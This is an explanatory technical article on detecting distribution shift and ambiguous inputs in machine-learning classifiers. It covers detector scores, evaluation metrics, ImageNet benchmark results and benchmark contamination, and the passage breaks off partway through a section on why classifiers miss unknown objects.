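# Detecting distribution shift and ambiguous inputs in machine-learning systems: methods and their limits

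## Distribution shift, ambiguity and how detectors are scored

A developer fits a machine-learning model to training data and then applies it to new inputs, assuming that they resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model now receives, which violates this assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Ambiguous inputs, which have more than one defensible reading or correct answer, are a separate problem that can occur without any shift.

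Neither problem produces an error message. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Unless a developer has built in a way to reject them, the classifier labels each selfie as a dish. The paper dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) still listed detecting drift among the field's challenges in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST that followed three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

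### What can shift

A distribution shift can change how often each input X occurs, how often each correct label Y occurs, or which label goes with which input.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons, where a cat should still be labelled a cat. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and alcohol consumption, but would have been useless for real patients.

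Semantic shift is the arrival of classes that the model never learned, such as the selfie in the food app. Label shift is a change in how common the known classes are: in winter more of a clinic's patients have flu, though flu produces the same symptoms as in summer. (The names are not stable. Yang and colleagues use "label shift" as another word for semantic shift.)

The remaining possibility, concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, the same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a model that learned the name used in one region gives the wrong one in another. If every cat counted as a dog from tomorrow, and every dog as a cat, the pictures would stay the same, so no method that examines only pictures could detect the change. More generally, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma*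 that detectors that work without labels can find changes only in the inputs. Repairing the model needs labels too, because it has to learn the new relation, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) identifies new labelled examples as the likely source.

Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the application. Most researchers want a classifier to classify the cartoon cat correctly and a detector to flag only new classes, and the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a test of both together. In medical imaging, Yang and colleagues note, a developer may prefer a model that rejects any input unlike its training data.

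### From features to probabilities

A neural classifier reaches its answer in stages, and detectors tap into different ones. The network first turns the picture into features, a list of internal numbers. One common image model, ViT-B/16, computes 768 of them, according to Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. A final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

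p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, the sum runs over all classes k, and T is the temperature, normally 1. If the logits are 3 for cat and 1 for dog, the classifier assigns 88% to cat and 12% to dog at T = 1, 62% and 38% at T = 4, and 98% and 2% at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature never changes which class ranks first. Developers adjust it mildly to improve calibration, the agreement between the classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between the two. Some OOD detectors use a very high temperature instead, and Yang and colleagues warn that the resulting numbers may no longer be meaningful as confidence.

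A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over its classes. A cat-and-dog classifier therefore cannot output "neither", so given a picture of a teapot, it splits the probability between cat and dog.

Entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. The 88–12 split above has an entropy of 0.53 bits, and the 62–38 split has 0.96 bits.

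### Two sources of uncertainty

An even split can arise from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data and remains even for a perfect model. The standard example, used in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to text, where a phrase with two meanings causes aleatoric uncertainty, and a model that learned mostly from English has epistemic uncertainty about a language with few written sources.

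To estimate the two separately, developers often use an ensemble: several networks that they train independently on the same task and whose probabilities they average. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement (formally, mutual information) represents epistemic uncertainty. If both networks in an ensemble of two answer 50–50 between cat and dog, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the average prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The total alone therefore doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. The split is only an estimate, because networks with the same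 gap in their training can agree on a wrong answer.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The softmax entropy of a single network separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. But for the clothing it could be low, high or in between, and it varied between networks trained on the same data.

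### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or wrong

People deciding whether to trust a model's output are likely to treat three questions as one: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether it is ambiguous, and whether the model will get it wrong. With a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, for example, the answers can differ.

| Input | Unfamiliar? | Ambiguous? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pencil drawing of a cat; the model answers "cat" | Yes | No | No |
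| A dim photo, of a kind common in training, that people label "cat" six times in ten; the model answers "cat", and it was a cat | No | Yes | No |
| A sharp photo of a Pomeranian, a breed common in training; the model answers "cat" | No | No | Yes |

The questions are related, because even the best possible rule is wrong four times in ten on photos like the dim one. But they call for different responses. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) describes a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant that was rare in training, a human expert should label the image, and the developer can add it to the training set. If the image contains too little information to decide, no amount of training data would help. The system should give a probability that reflects the uncertainty, and the patient may need further tests.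 If the file is not an ultrasound image, the system should reject it.

Weiss and colleagues define an input as truly ambiguous when more than one class has a real probability of being correct, so ambiguity is a property of the input and does not depend on a model's output. They examined the 300 images with the highest softmax entropy in a standard test set of handwritten digits and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. Many of the others were clear digits for which the model's prediction was uncertain. Among the 16 detectors they compared, those best at detecting ambiguous inputs were worse at detecting unfamiliar and invalid ones, and vice versa.

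Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that researchers justify OOD detectors as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes but test whether they can detect inputs from another dataset. Under that protocol, a detector gets credit for accepting a familiar picture even if the classifier mislabels it. In their own comparison, which scored methods on actual mistakes, the top softmax probability did best overall. Shin and Kim report the same pattern four years later. Familiarity can still help, however. When Shin and Kim combined softmax confidence with a measure of how typical an input's features are for its predicted class, the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 test settings, though the gains were small wherever confidence already worked well.

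Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why no single score can be best at everything. The ideal score for unfamiliarity is the input's density under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. This ratio does not depend on the classifier. The ideal score for predicting error is the classifier's expected loss on that input. They split this loss into an unavoidable part and the regret, which is the excess over the loss of the best possible predictor, and use the regret as their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

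They then ranked fourteen methods on 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each, once by how well each method found unfamiliar inputs and once by how well it found regret. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training data (near-OOD) and 0.04 when they hardly did (far-OOD). Repeating the regret ranking with fresh random seeds gave a correlation of 0.93, so chance does not explain the disagreement. The disagreement was smaller on photographs of faces with estimated ages, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

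### One input or many

A detector can judge a single input, a batch or a stream. If the share of dogs in an animal shelter's photographs rises from half to nine-tenths, the distribution has shifted, but every picture is still ordinary and no individual score rises. Detecting this shift requires comparing many inputs, for example with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same source. Batch tests can also miss a single unusual input, because one photograph of a teapot among ten thousand of pets barely changes the batch statistics.

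Detecting drift in a data stream requires choosing reference data to compare with the latest window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both a moving reference, which is the window just before the latest one, and a fixed reference, which is a set from before the drift. A detector with a moving reference can miss slow change because neighbouring windows always look alike. Using a fixed reference, it will detect slow change but may keep raising alarms long after the new state has become normal.

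Gower-Winter and colleagues show how much this choice matters. In their example, the average of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10. A monitor that compares the first half of the record with the second finds two averages about 5 apart, neither of which describes the data at the start or the end. They also call drift detection ill-posed, because nobody has a record of when drift occurred in real streams. Better accuracy after an alarm does not prove that the alarm was correct, because an alarm usually triggers retraining, and frequent retraining tends to improve accuracy whether or not the alarm was correct.

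Measurements of a model's behaviour also need a reference. To say that sensitivity to noise has increased, we need something to compare it with, such as an earlier version of the model tested on the same inputs with the same amount of noise. Attention breadth is how widely a component called an attention head spreads its weights over the items in its input. To say that it has changed, we need an earlier measurement and a way to compare inputs of different lengths.

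### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

Most detectors for single inputs produce an OOD score, a number that should be higher for stranger inputs. The operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Here are ten invented scores for the cat-and-dog classifier:

| Kind of input | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar (six photos of cats and dogs) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | wolf 0.35, fox 0.55, teapot 0.80, road map 0.90 |

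A threshold of 0.50 catches three of the four unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags one familiar photo. Lowering it to 0.30 catches all four but wrongly flags two familiar photos.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case, here an unfamiliar input, above a random negative one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The wolf outranks four familiar photos, the fox five, and the teapot and the road map all six, so the detector ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. The same calculation can measure how well a detector predicts errors, with the classifier's mistakes as the positive cases.

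FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. With only six familiar photos, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, which puts the threshold just above 0.60. The detector then also accepts the wolf and the fox, so FPR@95 is 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss half of the OOD inputs. Which detector is better can also depend on the measure, as it did for one of nine types of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error.

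FPR@95 has two opposite definitions in this literature. The one above follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines it as the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. By that definition, the detector in the table scores 33%, because it has to flag two of the six familiar inputs to catch all four unfamiliar ones.

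### Base rates

AUROC and FPR@95 don't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are, which heavily affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches every one of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

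The general formula, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives it, is

share of real alarms = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the proportion of positive cases, TPR the share of them that the detector catches and FPR the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. That paper concerns detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images in a feed were synthetic, 57% of the alarms from one single detector would be real, against 13% for an ensemble whose false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

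*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports that, in surveillance video, the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames produced a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour, even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset. At ten frames a second, an hour of video has 36,000 frames, so the detectors were flagging most of the ordinary footage, and the rarity of anomalies was only part of the problem.

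In the 1-in-1,000 example, by contrast, the detector catches every unfamiliar input, yet nearly all its alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of familiar inputs. The threshold used for FPR@95 wrongly flags 5% of them, fifty times as many.

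## Unknown objects shown to ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet-1k contains about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog. In the standard large-scale test of OOD detection, researchers show an ImageNet classifier both the validation photographs and pictures of objects from none of the 1,000 classes. A detector then has to pick out the pictures of unknown objects.

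Most detectors in this test are post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute an OOD score from its probabilities, logits or features. Some papers give familiar inputs higher scores, and in those cases the formulas below have the opposite sign. Researchers tend to report AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when its highest softmax probability is low:

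S = 1 − max p(c)

They did not claim that the probabilities are accurate. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90. Their experiments also gave an early sign that unfamiliar data are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech and was trained on newspaper text, the score detected tweets with an AUROC of 80 but weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with an AUROC of only 61.

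Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 8 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, and any information in their overall level disappears. Two other scores keep it. One is the maximum logit, S = −max z(c). The other is the energy, which combines all the logits:

S = E = −T · log Σ exp(z(k)/T)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference with two pictures. A classifier of ten everyday categories had a confidence of 1.0 for a picture of the kind it was trained on and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. With T = 1, the two scores are linked by

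log max p(c) = max z(c) + E

Familiar pictures tend to have a higher maximum logit and lower energy, which partly cancel in the softmax score, so it loses some of the signal. Across six OOD datasets, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC by only one point.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, so a high energy should indicate an unlikely input. (They avoid estimating the density of images with a generative model because earlier work had found such estimates unreliable for this purpose.) But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding 10 to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not fix the level of the energy, and researchers have to check for each network whether familiar inputs have lower energy.

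Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that familiar images tend to produce features of larger magnitude, which would explain why the maximum logit and energy scores did best in their tests on small images. However, *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive larger logits than others regardless of the evidence in the image. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

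A high runner-up logit also affects the three scores differently. It makes an input seem more unusual by the softmax score and less unusual by the energy score, and it doesn't change the maximum logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best score depends on the network. Softmax confidence worked best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

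### Scores from features

Logits are weighted sums of features, so they can leave out some of what the features contain. The Mahalanobis score works with the features directly. The developer computes the average feature vector μ(c) of each class from the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. For an input with features h, the squared distance to class c is

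d(c) = (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

and the OOD score is the distance to the nearest class, S = min d(c). The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions in which the training features hardly vary. A relative version of the score subtracts a background distance, computed from a single distribution fitted to all the classes together.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the Mahalanobis distance can depend strongly on the length of the feature vector, and that unfamiliar inputs with short vectors can be mistaken for familiar ones. It corrects this by dividing every feature vector by its length, h/‖h‖, before computing the averages, covariance and distance. Normalising also brings the features closer to the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes.

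The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) is the distance from an input's normalised features to the k-th closest normalised feature vector in the training set. An input with few training examples nearby gets a high score. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, but the developer has to store training features and search them for every new input.

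*ViM* (2022) combines features and logits. Training features vary mostly within a limited set of directions, the principal subspace, and the part of an input's features that lies outside it is the residual r. The method turns the length of the residual into the logit of an extra, virtual class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the OOD score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula as

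S = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σ exp(z(k)) + exp(α‖r‖))

The constant α is the average maximum logit on familiar data divided by the average length of the residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. The score is high when the residual is long and the real logits are low.

### Three scores worked out by hand

A hypothetical cat-and-dog classifier has three features. The first is the cat logit, the second is the dog logit, and the third affects neither logit. The average training features are (5, 1, 0) for cats and (1, 5, 0) for dogs. Within each class, the features vary independently, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25.

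| Input | Features | 1 − max p | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat | (5, 2, 0) | 0.047 | −5.05 | 1 |
| A teapot | (4, 1, 2) | 0.047 | −4.05 | 17 |
| A wolf | (2, 5, 0) | 0.047 | −5.05 | 1 |

For the teapot, e⁴ is 54.6 and e¹ is 2.7, which add up to 57.3. The probability of "cat" is 54.6/57.3, or 0.953, so the softmax score is 0.047. The energy is −log 57.3, or −4.05. The squared distance from the average cat is (4 − 5)²/1 + (1 − 1)²/1 + (2 − 0)²/0.25 = 17, and from the average dog it is 41, so the Mahalanobis score is 17.

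The softmax score does not separate the teapot from the cat, because the logits differ by 3 in both cases. The energy score separates them slightly, and the Mahalanobis score separates them clearly because of the third feature. None of the three scores detects the wolf, whose features resemble a dog's. Near-OOD inputs often have features similar to those of a training class, and some researchers conclude that such scores measure the wrong thing.

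### Negative labels

Another approach uses vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures to convert both pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space. Such a model classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of the class names. Since any phrase can serve as a label, a developer can also add names of things outside the known classes.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call these names negative labels and take a very large number of them from existing word collections. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, describe how the method chooses them: it searches WordNet, a database of English words, for entries that are least similar to the known class names. The OOD score is the share of the picture's total similarity that falls on the negative labels:

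S = Σ a(x, negative labels) / (Σ a(x, known classes) + Σ a(x, negative labels))

Here a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/τ), where cos(x, t) is the cosine similarity between picture x and label t, and τ is 0.01. Because τ is so small, slight differences in similarity produce large differences in weight. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and the negative label "teapot", with similarities of 0.25 and 0.27. Then "teapot" gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as "cat", and the score is 0.88.

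### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Papers used to test these scores on different datasets, and some tuned their methods on the same OOD images they reported results for. *OpenOOD v1.5* set a common procedure for about 40 methods. On ImageNet, it uses 45,000 validation images as the familiar test set. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K catalogue) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images). The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. For tuning, the benchmark sets aside 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O.

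ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to judge which unknown objects resemble the known ones. The benchmark therefore sorts its ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well detectors performed on them. This makes it partly true by definition that near-OOD is harder than far-OOD on ImageNet, although the size of the gap is still informative.

Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on this benchmark in *Don't Replace, Complement*. The table gives their AUROC for the scores described above on ResNet-50 (an older kind of image network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer).

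| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 68.3 | 83.5 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 92.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 93.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.6 | 90.3 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| ViM | 72.0 | 92.6 | 77.0 | 92.9 |

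The ranking of detectors depends on the network. Energy beats softmax confidence on far-OOD pictures with ResNet-50, but is much worse with the transformer. Normalising the features adds about 20 points to the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 and less than one on ViT-B/16. The most extreme case is ASH, which removes most of the values in a late layer before computing the energy. On ResNet-50 it had the best results of all 18 detectors, with 78.2 and 95.7. On ViT-B/16 it fell to 53.2 and 51.6, barely better than guessing. A developer who picks a detector from a leaderboard therefore needs to check that the result was for a network similar to their own.

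The detectors look worse when measured by FPR@95. On each of the three main networks that Shin and Kim tested, the best single detector accepted 63% to 66% of near-OOD pictures as familiar, compared with 20% to 25% of far-OOD pictures. Their explanation is that far-OOD pictures mostly fail to activate the features characteristic of the predicted class, while near-OOD pictures activate them much as familiar pictures do.

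Their own method, PLUS, adds a signal to existing detectors. For each class, it finds the 16 feature directions that the class activates most, then measures how unusual an input is along the directions of its predicted class. Adding this signal at a fixed weight raised near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried. Even so, the best combination on each of the three main networks reached an AUROC of only 81 to 82 and still accepted 61% to 63% of near-OOD pictures.

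### Unknown objects inside ImageNet itself

*In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found that popular OOD datasets contained objects from the ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts a picture of such an object is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The NINCO team took 400 pictures from each of eleven datasets and removed every one that showed an ImageNet object. Only 153 of the 400 pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, remained. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how this contamination affects the results of EVA02-L, a large, strong classifier. With the best detector for each dataset, the average FPR@95 was 22.6% on the full datasets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

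NINCO and a later benchmark, ImageNet-OOD, avoid this problem because people checked every picture. But their OOD pictures come from outside the ImageNet validation set, so they may also differ from it in ways unrelated to the object, and a detector can respond to those differences.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues presented in September 2026, removes that clue by taking its OOD pictures from the ImageNet validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class, 474 labelled "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 labelled "uncertain". Neither label was enough to show that a picture was OOD, so Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked all 2,597.

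Their annotators had five kinds of evidence for each picture:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest
- a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators judged each picture independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the picture received a verdict only if all three agreed. To count as OOD, a picture had to show an object the annotators could name and contain no object from the 1,000 classes. One such picture shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

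The annotators identified 655 OOD pictures of 522 different things. Another 962 pictures contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980, which the benchmark leaves out. Of the 474 pictures that the earlier project had placed outside ImageNet, 197 showed an ImageNet class. In more than half of the OOD pictures, the object is closely related to the original label, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument.

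Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, each with 21 detectors. The best combination, a 7-billion-parameter network called DINOv3 with the relative version of Mahalanobis++, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The contrast with earlier benchmarks is clearest for EVA02-L:

| OOD dataset | Pictures | Lowest FPR@95 with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
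| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The margin of error is less than four percentage points, so the small number of pictures does not explain the difference. The figures are, if anything, optimistic, because they show whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that dataset. EVA02-L may also have had an advantage on ImageNet-OOD. Its training data included ImageNet-21K, the source of that benchmark's pictures, so it may have contained some of the supposedly unknown objects.

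Every picture in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already misled the people who built ImageNet, so the dataset is not a random sample of the inputs a classifier might receive. A detector's error rate on these hard cases does not estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Vision-language models did better, but only with suitable negative labels. Without negative labels, the best of eight models had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. With words from WordNet as negative labels, the lowest FPR@95 was 68.9%. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and used those names instead, which lowered it to 51.3%. Combining both lists gave 51.2%, the lowest for any detector in the study.

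WordNet labels did poorly on these pictures because the method picks words that are far from every ImageNet class, while the pictures show things that are close to one. They did better than the generated names on more distant objects. On plant pictures, their average FPR@95 across the eight models was 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the generated names.

As a final check, the researchers used the correct names of the 522 unknown objects as negative labels. The lowest FPR@95 fell to 6.0%, which shows that the model's representation of the pictures contains enough information to separate the unknown objects from the known ones, and that the missing part is the right vocabulary. This detector isn't usable in practice because nobody has a list of the unknown objects in advance.

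### A trained class in the OOD set

Contamination can also affect the data used to fit a detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a case while testing a detector that disables parts of the model and measures how the output changes. On a benchmark of documents, its AUROC was 32.6, well below the 50 expected from guessing, which suggested that it systematically ranked the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the others.

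The OOD class in this test was memos, but the model's training data included memos, and so did the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 91.1. The Mahalanobis score rose from 55.5 to 93.7 and the nearest-neighbour score from 63.4 to 92.4. The earlier low scores came from the design of Balachandran's test and would have made reasonable detectors look useless.

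Balachandran turned this into a test for contaminated benchmarks. It compares a simple classifier given labels for both groups with detectors given only familiar data. If the classifier separates the groups almost perfectly while the best detector scores below 65, the OOD class may have been part of training. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised a false alarm in one of 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs. In that pair, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, had to detect pictures from the similar dataset CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes this result to the difficulty of the pair, so such contamination does not seem to be common in standard benchmarks.

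### Gains that come from recognising the dataset

Fitting a detector on OOD data can make it look better than it is. Some methods use examples of OOD data to choose a constant, weight several scores or train a small classifier. Researchers usually then test the detector on other pictures from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this test can show that the detector hasn't just memorised individual pictures, but not that it hasn't learned to recognise the dataset. For example, if the OOD data are all plants, the detector could learn to flag anything that looks like a plant, so it would do well on new pictures of plants but might miss other unknown objects.

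Lee and Kang therefore compared two procedures. In the usual one, they fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the hold-out procedure, they fitted the detector on the benchmark's other OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out. Both procedures used the same familiar data and test pictures. They compared them on 11 ImageNet networks and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100. The baseline was a score that needs no fitting on OOD data.

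| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting on OOD data | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit on features, usual procedure | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Linear fit on features, whole dataset held out | 91.7 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit appears to gain 9.8 points over the baseline, but it gains only 2.5 on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so a developer who trusted the usual procedure would have installed a detector that was worse than one with no fitting.

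The usual procedure overstates AUROC more when the fit can use the identity of the classes. Lee and Kang showed this with the list of Mahalanobis distances from an input to each class. In its original order, the list reveals which classes the input is close to. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest removes that information but keeps the same numbers. On ImageNet, the procedure overstated AUROC by 8.3 points with the original list and by 3.1 with the sorted one. Ordinary overfitting, where a model has too many parameters for its data, does not explain the effect. When Lee and Kang kept the inputs the same and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the hold-out result hardly changed.

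They also derived a formula for the gap in the case of a linear fit:

gap = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the shift from the average features of the familiar data to those of the OOD dataset, and θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. The formula measures how far apart the two groups are in feature space, not AUROC. If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction from the familiar data, θ would be zero and a fit on some of them would work on the rest. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97, so developers can estimate the gap from the data they used for fitting.

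Training a classifier on OOD data carries a similar risk. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. Wang and colleagues found that the method was nearly perfect on standard small benchmarks but did poorly on large ones, and they attribute much of its success to overlap between the training and test outliers. Similarly, in OpenOOD v1.5, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Outlier Exposure had the best near-OOD result by about seven points, but one of the two near-OOD test sets resembled its training outliers. On far-OOD data, several methods that used no outliers did better than Outlier Exposure.

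One common tuning practice, choosing a single constant on the OOD dataset that the benchmark reserves for validation, passed the hold-out test. Lee and Kang tried this with a score equal to the smallest class distance minus a multiple of the variance of the class distances. When they chose the multiple on the validation dataset, the usual and hold-out results differed by at most 0.02 points on either benchmark. When they instead chose it on the dataset used for testing, the usual procedure overstated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. However, the score tuned on the validation dataset was only 0.3 points better than the untuned baseline on ImageNet, and it was 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100.

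## Why a classifier trained on known classes misses unknown ones

On ImageNet, even the best detectors accept most near-OOD images as familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores will not solve this, because the problem comes from relying on a classifier trained only on known classes.

A network trained to separate cars from trucks has to learn features that differ between the two. It may not learn features that register fur or legs, because the task doesn't require them. If a dog happens to have a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence.

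Scores computed from this network therefore don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A feature-based score, such as the Mahalanobis score, measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. A logit-based score, such as softmax confidence, measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign. Both can detect new objects when those objects happen to produce unusual features or uncertain predictions, but training doesn't ensure that they will. Li and colleagues don't think detecting such objects is hard in itself, because dogs and trucks, for example, look so different that a network trained to separate them could do so easily.

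### New objects with familiar features

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on small pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test pictures correctly. When they then gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from pictures of the three known classes with an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing.

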